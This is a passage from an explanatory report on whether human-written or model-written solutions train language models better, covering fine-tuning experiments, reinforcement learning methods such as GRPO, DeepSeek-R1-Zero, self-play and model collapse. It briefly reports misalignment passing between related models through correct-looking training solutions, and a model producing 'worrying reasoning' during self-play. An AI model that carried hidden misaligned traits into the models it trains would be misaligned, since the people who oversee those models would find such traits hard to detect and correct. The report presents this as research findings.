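| Human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model following instructions | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
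| Version 4, edited by a model that also saw example traces | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Solutions from an ordinary, non-reasoning model | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |

Fine-tuning on just 20 QwQ traces raised the base model's pass@1 to 17.1%, compared with 11.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model more than twice its size. Fine-tuning on human solutions helped very little. With 20 example traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the base model scored 5.4%, about the same as after training on the best human set.

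The volunteers tried hard to write solutions a model could learn from. For version 1, they recorded their thinking in great detail, with instructions not to copy the style of models like DeepSeek-R1. Version 2 divided each solution into labelled phases, with a "But wait..." wherever the solver hit an obstacle. Version 3 added a stage of trying special cases and simpler problems, which the paper calls "going back to the first grade." Version 4 rearranged the steps to follow the order of discovery, as in a model's trace. People usually solve a problem informally and write it up afterwards, so they tend to state a conclusion and then justify it. A model's trace might instead show that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then state that the triangle is equilateral.

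None of the rewrites beat version 1. Du and colleagues blame after-the-fact writing and the mixture of styles among several volunteers, since one model writes much more uniformly than a group of people. Their results fit the second explanation better. Version 4, which was meant to repair the order, scored 4.5%, while a model's edit that made the text more uniform and less than half as long scored 10.0%. But the editing model was shown example traces from QwQ, so its edit may also have added other features of QwQ's traces.

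It is also unclear why the QwQ traces worked. Removing the ten most common reasoning phrases, such as "but wait", left pass@1 at 18.7%. Traces with wrong final answers gave 21.2%, slightly more than the correct ones. Traces averaging 2,400 tokens, shorter than any of the unedited human versions, gave 19.7%. The paper concludes that the underlying structure of the reasoning matters, but "structure" here mostly means whatever is left after ruling out the other explanations.

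The 14-point gap is not a reliable estimate of the general difference between human and model solutions. The experiment has only 50 problems, and only one base model responded. With the same QwQ traces, a 7-billion-parameter model stayed below the 72B comparison model and a 14-billion one barely passed it. The researchers also chose their training settings using only the QwQ traces. When they trained on those traces with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's weights) ten times higher, the score fell from 19.3% to 6.5%, and with one ten times lower it fell to 8.5%. A bad setting can lower the score nearly as much as switching to human solutions did, and nobody checked whether the human solutions needed a different one.

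QwQ also had to be trained to reason, and Du and colleagues name reinforcement learning and distillation from a stronger model as the two approaches that have worked. Their experiment shows how easily reasoning skill can be transferred from an existing model to another, which is less useful to a developer whose model is already the best. They also trained on one kind of solution at a time, whereas a floor of, say, 30% would allow a mixture. Their results don't show whether including some human solutions in a mostly model-written set would worsen the results or make no difference.

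### Does it help when people show their working?

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Simonds and Lau (2024), in *REL*, wanted to reproduce the exploratory style of OpenAI's o1, which hid its reasoning from users. Their "worked solutions" began with a person talking through a past AIME problem into speech-to-text software. In one, about a frog jumping between lilypads, the solver misreads the number of lilypads, corrects himself, then says it "looks like some kind of like Markov chain problem."

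They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on up to 100 of these worked solutions. It scored 18.9%, up from 6.7% without fine-tuning. When trained on 1,000 official AIME solutions, which go straight to the answer, it scored 5.6%. The model trained on worked solutions wrote longer answers, averaging 2,152 tokens instead of 826. The one trained on official solutions wrote shorter answers as its training data increased.

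The paper describes the test in one passage as AIME 2024, with three attempts at its 30 problems, and in another as AIME problems from 2023 and earlier, the source of the training problems. The first description appears to be right, because the scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 90 (17 for the worked solutions, 5 for the official ones and 6 for the original model). In that case, the test and training problems did not overlap, but the worked solutions' whole advantage over the official ones is 12 more correct answers across three attempts at 30 problems.

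This result only partly supports human data, because people didn't write the final text alone. GPT-4o mini and o1-mini expanded the dictated notes, adding brainstorming and checks, and a person then edited the result. Under a strict definition of human data, the worked solutions are at least partly synthetic. The experiment therefore shows that models learn better from written-out thinking than from a polished answer, but it gives little evidence about whether a human or a model should write it. The people did contribute something the models lacked. Simonds and Lau found that prompting a model to reflect or backtrack produced only superficial checking, and that their fine-tuned models used tactics such as trial and error only if the human examples had used them.

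Du and colleagues had the same trouble with ordinary models. They asked one to think aloud and correct itself, and even to make deliberate mistakes in its solutions and then fix them, but training on thousands of the results left the student model at about 12%. So having a model write the solutions isn't enough either. Since *REL*, traces from reasoning models have become freely available, so developers no longer need a person to supply the exploration.

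### The same human solution in a model's words

Researchers can separate authorship from content by having a model reword a human solution while keeping its reasoning. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shape of Thought* with MATH, a set of competition problems, and MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python exercises. Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, paraphrased the human solutions without adding details. It also wrote its own solutions, which the researchers sorted into correct and incorrect. The table shows the percentage of test problems each student model solved at its best point in training.

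| Task and student model | Human | Human, paraphrased | Model-written, correct | Model-written, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 17 | 20 | 23 | 19 |
| MATH, Gemma 9B | 30 | 37 | 34 | 32 |
| MBPP, Gemma 2B | 22 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| MBPP, Llama 8B | 40 | 45 | 49 | 43 |
| MBPP, Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 46 | 47 | 45 |

Paraphrasing the human solutions closed at least half of the gap in every case, and for the larger Gemma model, training on the paraphrases worked better than training on the model's own solutions. So much of what these students gained from model-written data came from its wording rather than from better reasoning.

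How a human-data floor treats rephrased data therefore matters even more here than in pretraining. If paraphrased human solutions count as human, a developer could meet a high floor and lose little capability, at least with short solutions like these. If they count as synthetic, the developer has to meet the floor with the original human solutions, which give the worst training results.

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to hard problems. Experts writing for human readers skip steps that seem obvious, and the paper finds that training directly on their solutions can make a model worse. Instead, the student model reads the expert's solution and writes its own detailed trace, filling in the skipped steps and implied calculations. A person still provides the key ideas, but a model writes the training text.

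### Learning from its own solutions

The students in these experiments mostly learned from a larger or better-trained model. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, had already shown that training a model on its own solutions could work better than training it on human ones. They used PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The researchers kept up to ten per problem that had the correct answer, fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next batch. For code, the model made 64 attempts at each of 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, and the researchers used test cases to check them.

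Training on these solutions beat training on human-written ones in both subjects, especially for the larger version of PaLM 2. The method added about 6 points on both MATH and APPS compared with the model before fine-tuning. The comparison with human-written solutions favoured the model, because its training set had several solutions per problem and the human set had one. So Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 5,000 MATH problems with one solution per problem in each set, and training on the model's solutions still gave better results.

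This matters for developers at the frontier, because it removes the objection that the student is only copying a stronger teacher. But the human solutions in MATH are short and meant for readers who can fill in the gaps, so the experiment compares explained answers with compressed ones as well as models with people. The method also depended on people for its problems, and for the answers and test cases that decided which solutions to keep. (Reinforcement learning takes the use of a model's own scored attempts much further.)

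### Comparisons in code

Code is a slightly different case, because a program can be correct and complete without any explanation. *LeetCodeDataset* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model solutions to about 2,600 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The human solutions came from public code repositories, and the researchers confirmed that LeetCode accepted them. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote the model solutions, which had to pass an average of more than 100 automatic tests per problem. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on each set.

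| Test | Trained on human code | Trained on model-written code |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 55.5% | 79.9% |
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 53.4% | 77.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (recent contest problems) | 14.0% | 15.4% |
| New LeetCode problems | 10.9% | 12.5% |

The advantage is large on easy tests and almost disappears on hard ones. On the LeetCode test, the difference is four problems out of 256. If the model-written code had taught the student much better problem-solving, the advantage should have been larger on the harder tests.

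More likely, training on the human code, which had few comments and little reasoning, damaged skills the student already had. Such damage can be large. In *PriFT* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning lowered one capable small model's score on a stricter version of HumanEval by 14.6 points. Xia and colleagues don't report the student's score before fine-tuning alongside these results, so this explanation remains a guess. Their model-written set also had some human help, since they showed the model parts of a human solution as a hint when it kept failing a problem.

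Other comparisons in code also favour model-written solutions, with exceptions. In the MBPP results from Chandra and colleagues, training on model-written programs gave better results than training on correct human ones, even when the model-written programs had failed their tests. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024), Mistral-7B scored 35.4% after training on GPT-4's solutions to MBPP and 27.6% after training on human ones. But Llama 2 scored 20.2% with GPT-4's solutions and 20.0% with human ones, and on HumanEval it did slightly worse with solutions from Claude 3.5 than with human ones. Those HumanEval runs had only 82 training examples each, so small differences mean little.

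Models can also write the programming tasks. Xia and colleagues trained the same student model on two collections of model-written coding exercises from the Magicoder project, with 75,000 and 111,000 examples. The models used open-source code as a starting point for one of the collections. The student did better on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench when trained on the 2,600 LeetCode problems with checked model solutions than on either collection, though it did slightly worse on new LeetCode problems. The datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of who wrote the tasks, but the result suggests that good human-written problems are worth far more per example than human-written solutions.

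All of this concerns small, self-contained programs. Coding agents work in large codebases, where they open files, run tests, try a change and undo it. A developer can train them on *trajectories*, which are records of these steps. The usual human record is a commit, which contains the finished change and perhaps a one-line message. Like an official contest solution, a commit gives the result with little explanation, so it would probably teach an agent less than a full trajectory. This is an extrapolation from contest problems, however, and a person's commit may also contain knowledge of a project that an agent's successful run does not.

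### Why model traces are easier to learn from

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that a model learns better from text that it already finds probable. Researchers usually measure this with *perplexity*. For a solution of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | everything before it) )

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean the text was more surprising to it. Ren and colleagues found that answers from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and the student models themselves all had much lower perplexity than human answers to the same questions. The loss figures from Chandra and colleagues show a similar difference. Before training, their Gemma 2B gave the next token a geometric mean probability of about 42% in human solutions and about 57% in correct model-written ones. This is expected, since models write by choosing likely words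 and have trained on much of the same text.

Surprising text probably does harm by forcing larger changes to the model's weights, which can overwrite other skills. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, Mistral-7B solved 41.3% of a set of school mathematics problems before any fine-tuning. That fell to 26.4% when it was trained on human solutions to algebra problems, and rose to 55.3% when it was trained instead on GPT-4's solutions to the same algebra problems. Two later methods apply this idea. *PriFT* weights the training text by the probability the original pretrained model assigns to it, which reduced the drop in score on the stricter HumanEval from 14.6 points to 4.3 and improved mathematics scores as well. *Mind the Gap* (2025) replaces training solutions with the student model's own correct answers where possible, and otherwise with versions that a model has rewritten in its own words.

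Predictability can't be the whole explanation, though. When Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on traces full of invented formulas and false lemmas, its accuracy fell from 12% to 8%, even though the text was about as predictable as the correct model-written solutions. Paraphrasing the human solutions lowered their perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, which seems too small a change to explain the gains.

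The advantage of model-written text may also come partly from earlier training. *Learning to Reason* (2025) used two base models, one of which had already trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Such a model will find similar traces easier to predict. If this kind of earlier training is common, a floor on human data in pretraining could make human solutions somewhat easier to learn from later, and the capability lost to a floor at one stage would depend on the floor at the other. A pretraining floor is unlikely to remove the difference entirely, because Ren and colleagues saw it in Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, which came out before reasoning models. Both had, however, been through their own post-training.

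*REL* best supports the explanation that visible exploration helps the student learn. A trace that shows trying an idea, noticing a problem and changing course gives the student an example of each step, whereas a polished solution shows only the path that worked. Extra words alone don't help. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4 for more detailed, step-by-step solutions to the algebra problems, which raised the average length from about 330 tokens to 450 and lowered Mistral's score from 30.2% to 23.9%. Adding headings and a "But wait..." to human solutions had no effect.

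A model can also write many solutions to the same problem. Singh and colleagues got better results from several solutions per problem than from one. But generating three times as many solutions in a single round gave 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.9% when they retrained the model between rounds. In a much smaller experiment by Du and colleagues, five solutions to each of 10 problems worked about as well as one solution to each of 50. Variety seems to help once there is a reasonable amount of data, and people could match it only by writing far more.

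Finally, a verifier can throw out solutions that fail, though how much this helps depends on how hard the task is. On school mathematics, Chandra's student models learned as much from solutions with wrong answers as from correct ones, probably because most of the steps were still sound. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach an exact target, Gemma 2B scored 36% after training on correct traces and only 16% after training on incorrect ones.

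Checking the final answer also lets bad reasoning through. One of Gemma-2-27B's training solutions double-counts some ways of choosing four courses and misses others, yet reaches the right answer, 9. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten of the model's "correct" solutions and found fundamentally flawed reasoning in four. Answer checks are even less useful for stopping a student model from inheriting traits, because Cloud and colleagues saw misalignment pass between models through correct solutions. Those models were closely related, and a model closely related to the student is also likely to write the text the student learns from most easily.

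## How far can reinforcement learning go without human solutions?

Supervised fine-tuning needs a solution to imitate, written by a person or a model, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a problem and a way to check the answer. Developers using reinforcement learning can therefore leave out human solutions altogether, and this has worked very well in mathematics and code. People still contribute a great deal, mainly through the pretraining text, the problems and the checks.

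### How a model learns from its own attempts

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is now common. The model writes several attempts at one problem, with some randomness so that they differ. A verifier gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

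advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update changes the model's weights to make the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The full formula also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. The updated model then writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

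Rare successes count for more. If only 1 of the 8 attempts is correct, its advantage is +2.65. But if all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 8 succeed. The method therefore needs a starting model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

### The precedent in Go

The best-known case for dropping human examples is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned from strong human players' games before playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and started with random moves. Silver and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that after three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

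That score exaggerates the benefit of removing human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and search method. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it shared most of those improvements but was first trained on human games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Zero therefore did not need human games to become at least as strong as a program that started with them.

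The program's successor, AlphaZero, did the same in chess and shogi with only the rules as input, as Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. Board games suit this approach unusually well because a program can play endless practice games and the rules always determine who won. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that mathematics has no single starting position from which every problem follows, so somebody has to supply the problems.

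### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

Developers usually fine-tune a model on example solutions before reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and rewarded it only for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

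During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each problem 16 times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Its attempts also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternatives, though nobody had given it examples of this in post-training.

However, the base model had seen plenty of reasoning in pretraining. Its 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books included a large amount of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this exposure allowed the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. They did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

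People also supplied most of the problems. The data for reinforcement learning included 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and contests and 17,000 programming problems from contests. The developers left out mathematical proofs because they had no reliable way to check them. For some programming problems whose official tests were not public, an older DeepSeek model wrote code to generate new tests. The developers then used contest submissions already known to be right or wrong to find out which tests worked.

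R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To train the more usable DeepSeek-R1, the developers brought back some curated examples. They took correct solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators reworded some of them in a conversational style. A model then rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results. The paper describes the motive as "primarily product-driven."

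The table shows scores for R1-Zero and for three stages in the training of R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | After imitating the curated examples | After the first round of reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics contest) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
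| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

The fall to 59.0 on AIME doesn't show that human examples hurt reasoning, because at that stage the model had imitated only a few thousand examples and had not yet done any reinforcement learning of its own. The examples were also R1-Zero's solutions in friendlier language, so none of these stages tests the effect of starting from solutions that people wrote themselves.

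The final R1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero and writes better code. But it is barely ahead on AIME, 4 points behind on the science questions and 9 points behind on the Chinese contest. Part of the loss may come from a reward for using one language, which the developers say slightly lowered performance. Making the model's reasoning easier for people to read may therefore slightly reduce its capability, even without a floor on human data.

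Between the two rounds of reinforcement learning, R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning on about 805,000 examples, most of them its own checked solutions. General tasks such as writing and translation made up 22% of the examples but 6% of the tokens. Even if people had written all of those general answers, which they did not, the human share of tokens would have been about 6%. DeepSeek relied more on human annotation for tasks where it had no reliable automatic check.

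### Models that write their own problems

Writing problems and reliable checks takes a lot of work. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) cites AppWorld, a training environment for software agents whose creators reported that generating its data took five months of human effort. Several projects therefore have the model write the problems as well as solve them.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to set coding tasks and to solve them, starting from a single program that returns its input. The tasks come in three forms. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds 1. The model might have to predict the output for an input of 3, find an input that gives 7, or work out the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs. Python runs the program to check the answer. The model also gets a reward for setting a task, equal to the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they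 all fail. A task that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts gets a reward of 0.75, so the reward favors tasks that are hard but not impossible.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored higher on average than models trained on tens of thousands of curated problems. This result depends on the starting model. The scores in the second self-written row below are the starting scores plus the reported gains.

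| Starting model | Training problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 484,000 curated mathematics problems | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Its own | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
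| Qwen2.5-7B | Its own | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The self-written tasks gave the best average with the coding model, but the curated problems did slightly better with the ordinary model and with Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison models came from different projects with different training methods, so small gaps are not meaningful. Still, a model given no human-written problems during reinforcement learning came close to models given tens of thousands.

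Zhao and colleagues also saw the Llama model occasionally produce worrying reasoning, which they present as a reason for more safety research. It is unclear whether the absence of human-written problems contributed to this reasoning.

Wei and colleagues doubt this approach can go very far, because the model learns only what it can work out from its existing knowledge and the rules of Python. A person who practised alone with a Python interpreter might master the language but would never learn what is in real software projects.

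Self-play SWE-RL uses real software projects. One model explores a codebase, removes or reverts some of the code so that tests fail, and weakens the tests to hide the damage. Automatic checks confirm that the bug is real. The same model then tries to repair the code, with the removed tests as its only description of what the code should do.

This training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests built from real software problems. Throughout training, the model scored higher than one trained with the same settings and codebases but on human-written bug reports and tests. This is better evidence than the Absolute Zero comparison because the two models were much more alike, and it suggests that human-written tasks can be less useful than tasks a model creates for itself.

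But the model still depended heavily on human work. Presumably people wrote most of the code it broke, and repairing that code often meant rebuilding the original. The checks also required the test files to exist in the original project. Wei and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of existing tests, which means nobody had to tell the model where the tests were or how to run them.

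### Why self-written problems go wrong

A model rewarded for writing hard problems may learn to write bad ones. When Wei and colleagues simply asked a model for bugs, it made superficial one-line changes, and they had to rewrite the instructions to get better ones. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a system that writes and solves programming specifications. The system needed curated starting examples and several other mechanisms to remain stable.

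Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied the problem over much longer training runs. They used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model wrote practice theorems and another tried to prove them. Without quality control, over 80% of the new theorems eventually had long conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". These theorems were hard to prove but did little to improve the second copy.

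They solved this by asking for a practice problem related to a specific unsolved one and having a third copy of the model score its relevance and clarity. According to their fitted curves, this would eventually solve 7% more of the target problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of them than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The comparison favored the small model, which had trained on the same problems throughout and generated over 6 million attempts, while the larger model had four attempts at each problem.

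People were involved here too. Most of the 3,323 target problems were human mathematics problems that a model had translated into Lean, and the researchers read the practice problems to refine the instructions for the scoring model. According to *SWE-growth* (2026), a newer method called Anchored Self-Play limits drift in the bugs a model writes for itself by returning to a set of reference examples. If those examples must come from people, a developer would have a reason to keep some human data even without a floor, though perhaps only a little.

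### AlphaProof

Formal proof is the part of mathematics most like a board game, because Lean can check every step. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used this checking to solve three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver-medal score, though it needed days of computation.

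Hubert and colleagues first pretrained the system's network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. For the main stage of training, they collected about 1 million problems in ordinary language, and a model turned them into 80 million Lean statements. The system tried to prove or disprove each one. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful, because it gave the system another statement to settle.

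Reinforcement learning took AlphaProof well beyond what it had learned from the human proofs. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variations on the problem and trained on those before trying again. This raised the share of problems solved on two sets of competition problems by 15 percentage points compared with 12 hours of search per problem on one processor.

The systems differ in what they still take from people:

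| System | Before reinforcement learning | Source of the problems | Source of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Nothing | Rules of Go | Rules of Go |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretraining on web pages and books | Mostly exams, contests and other human sources | Answer keys and tests |
| Absolute Zero | A pretrained language model | The model | Python |
| Self-play SWE-RL | A fine-tuned coding model | The model, by breaking existing code | Tests already in the project |
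| AlphaProof | Pretraining and human proofs | Human problems in a model's translation | Lean |

People also designed the reward in every case. Outside Go, every system began with a model trained on an enormous amount of existing text, and nobody has shown that a language model can reach these results without that training.

### When every attempt fails

Human solutions might matter most for problems that the model never solves. Reinforcement learning gets no signal from these problems, so some researchers give the model a worked solution.

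*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) split expert solutions into steps and rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for writing similar steps. If the model's step and the expert's are each 50 characters long and 30 characters match, the reward is (2 × 30) / (50 + 50) = 0.6. Because similar steps earn partial credit, the model can learn something even when its final answer would have been wrong. On 1,000 hard problems, ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse and ordinary reinforcement learning helped only slightly. The step-by-step reward worked better than either, and following it with ordinary reinforcement learning worked best.

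In *SuperRL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model imitates a worked solution, and otherwise it learns from its attempts as usual. They trained models on five datasets and tested each model on seven. Their method beat plain reinforcement learning in 24 of the 35 comparisons and lost in 10. With the smallest and hardest training set, which had 817 problems, it lost five of seven comparisons. This fits the theory poorly, since worked solutions should help most on hard problems.

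These experiments support having demonstrations available, but not necessarily human ones. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the "expert" solutions that Deng and colleagues used, and Liu and colleagues count both human solutions and model-written traces as suitable demonstrations. But a frontier developer may have no stronger model to use, and a person's solution may be the only one available for a problem that no model can solve. The developer could still have a model reword that solution to make it easier to learn from, as with the rewritten expert solutions in fine-tuning.

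Bailey and colleagues suggest that a stuck model could also practise on easier problems that lead towards the hard one. Their target problems are well within human ability, so it isn't clear how well this would work at the edge of what people know.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems are close to learning all they can from human data in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. Human data doesn't contain theorems and discoveries that people haven't made yet, so a system has to find them through its own experience. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that a model trained to copy human reasoning can never do better than its examples.

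If that is right, requiring a large share of human data would hold models back more as they improve. But some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using what it gained in pretraining. Their main evidence comes from *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time. It has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90%, pass@1 rises by 89 percentage points, but pass@256 rises by only about 8.

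*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) found reinforcement learning often improved a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1), but did not increase the range of problems it could solve in many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. The range may shrink because a model that has settled on a few reliable approaches stops trying an unusual one that occasionally worked.

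Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find where in a model's answers the gain from reinforcement learning arises. Reinforcement learning had raised the pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

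So the original model already had most of the skills it needed. But a typical answer was over 6,000 tokens long, so 4% is about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything the model writes after it. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether just making the original model favour its most probable answers would give the same benefit. This helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME, so in their experiments reinforcement learning did more than strengthen the model's existing preferences.

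There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if the problems come in the right order. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that standard training can't do this because every attempt fails on the problems that require new methods. Bailey and colleagues' practice problems address the same difficulty, and their fitted curves suggest that training with these problems has a higher ceiling than reinforcement learning on the original problems alone.

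Most of the sceptical evidence comes from small models and fairly short training, so the results may not hold for much longer runs. Zhang and colleagues used a version of their main model from step 460, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. On the other side, AlphaGo Zero shows that self-play can go beyond human knowledge in a game with perfect rules, but not that it will do so in science.

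A floor on human data that displaced reinforcement learning would reduce capability even if reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, because a model that solves a problem 90% of the time is far more useful than one that solves it 1% of the time.

### Why a floor is hard to apply

A developer can replace a synthetic web page with a human one, but can't make the same swap in reinforcement learning, which compares the model's own attempts and adjusts the probability of each. Liu and colleagues explain that such methods learn only from what the current model writes and have trouble using good solutions from elsewhere. To use human solutions, the developer would usually have to train the model to imitate them in a separate step.

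R1-Zero's training also generated far more text than a set of human solutions would contain. It made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems in every step, or about 5.3 million attempts in the whole run. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, the total would be nearly 27 billion tokens, and a floor of 50% would require the same amount of human text. The volunteers in the experiment by Du and colleagues wrote solutions of about 3,000 tokens. If DeepSeek had a human solution of that length for each of its 26,000 mathematics problems, it would have to train on every solution about 340 times. The volunteers' solutions barely improved a model in that experiment, so this much repetition would probably waste compute and might damage the model.

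A rule could instead require people to write a minimum share of the problems. R1-Zero would probably meet this rule easily, while Absolute Zero would fail it. For AlphaProof, the answer depends on whether its 80 million Lean statements, which a model translated from problems people wrote, count as human. Self-play SWE-RL is just as hard to classify, since the model creates the bugs but the code and tests come from existing projects.

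Requiring human-written problems would reduce capability much less than requiring human-written solutions, but it might also improve safety less. The model would still write all the text it learns to produce, and it is unclear whether human-written problems alone would stop unwanted traits from passing from one generation of models to the next.

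## Where does human data still do better?

Human-written solutions are a poor way to teach a model mathematics, but mathematics is an unusual subject because a program can check the answers. In other subjects, a developer may want some human data for capability alone, and a required minimum below that amount would not reduce capability. The best-known reason to use human data is to prevent model collapse, but that probably takes less of it than people often assume. The case for human data is stronger for new facts, judgments of quality, and professional work that no program can grade.

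### How rare things vanish

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides model collapse into two phases. Early on, models lose the rare parts of the original data. Later, their output narrows until it hardly resembles that data. The main cause is that each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output, and that sample can miss things.

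A corpus of 1,000 sentences might contain 100 rare facts that each appear once. If a model learns all the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, each rare fact has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing, so about 63 of the 100 survive. The next model trains only on the new sentences, so it can't recover the lost facts. About 47 are left after the second round, 27 after the fifth and 16 after the tenth. A fact that started in 50 sentences has less than one chance in a thousand of disappearing over the same ten rounds.

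If people write 100 of the 1,000 sentences in every round and mention each rare fact once per 1,000 sentences on average, a lost fact can return. In the long run, about a third of the rare facts are present at any time, compared with 63% in a fresh corpus written entirely by people.

Real models also learn imperfectly, which adds to the loss. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of that text, and trained the next copy on the continuations. Perplexity on human text was 34 for the model trained on the original data and 20 to 28 points higher (worse) for later generations. Performance declined only slightly in the runs that kept 10% of the original data and trained for twice as long. The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the loss of unusual text because it looks for highly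 probable continuations.

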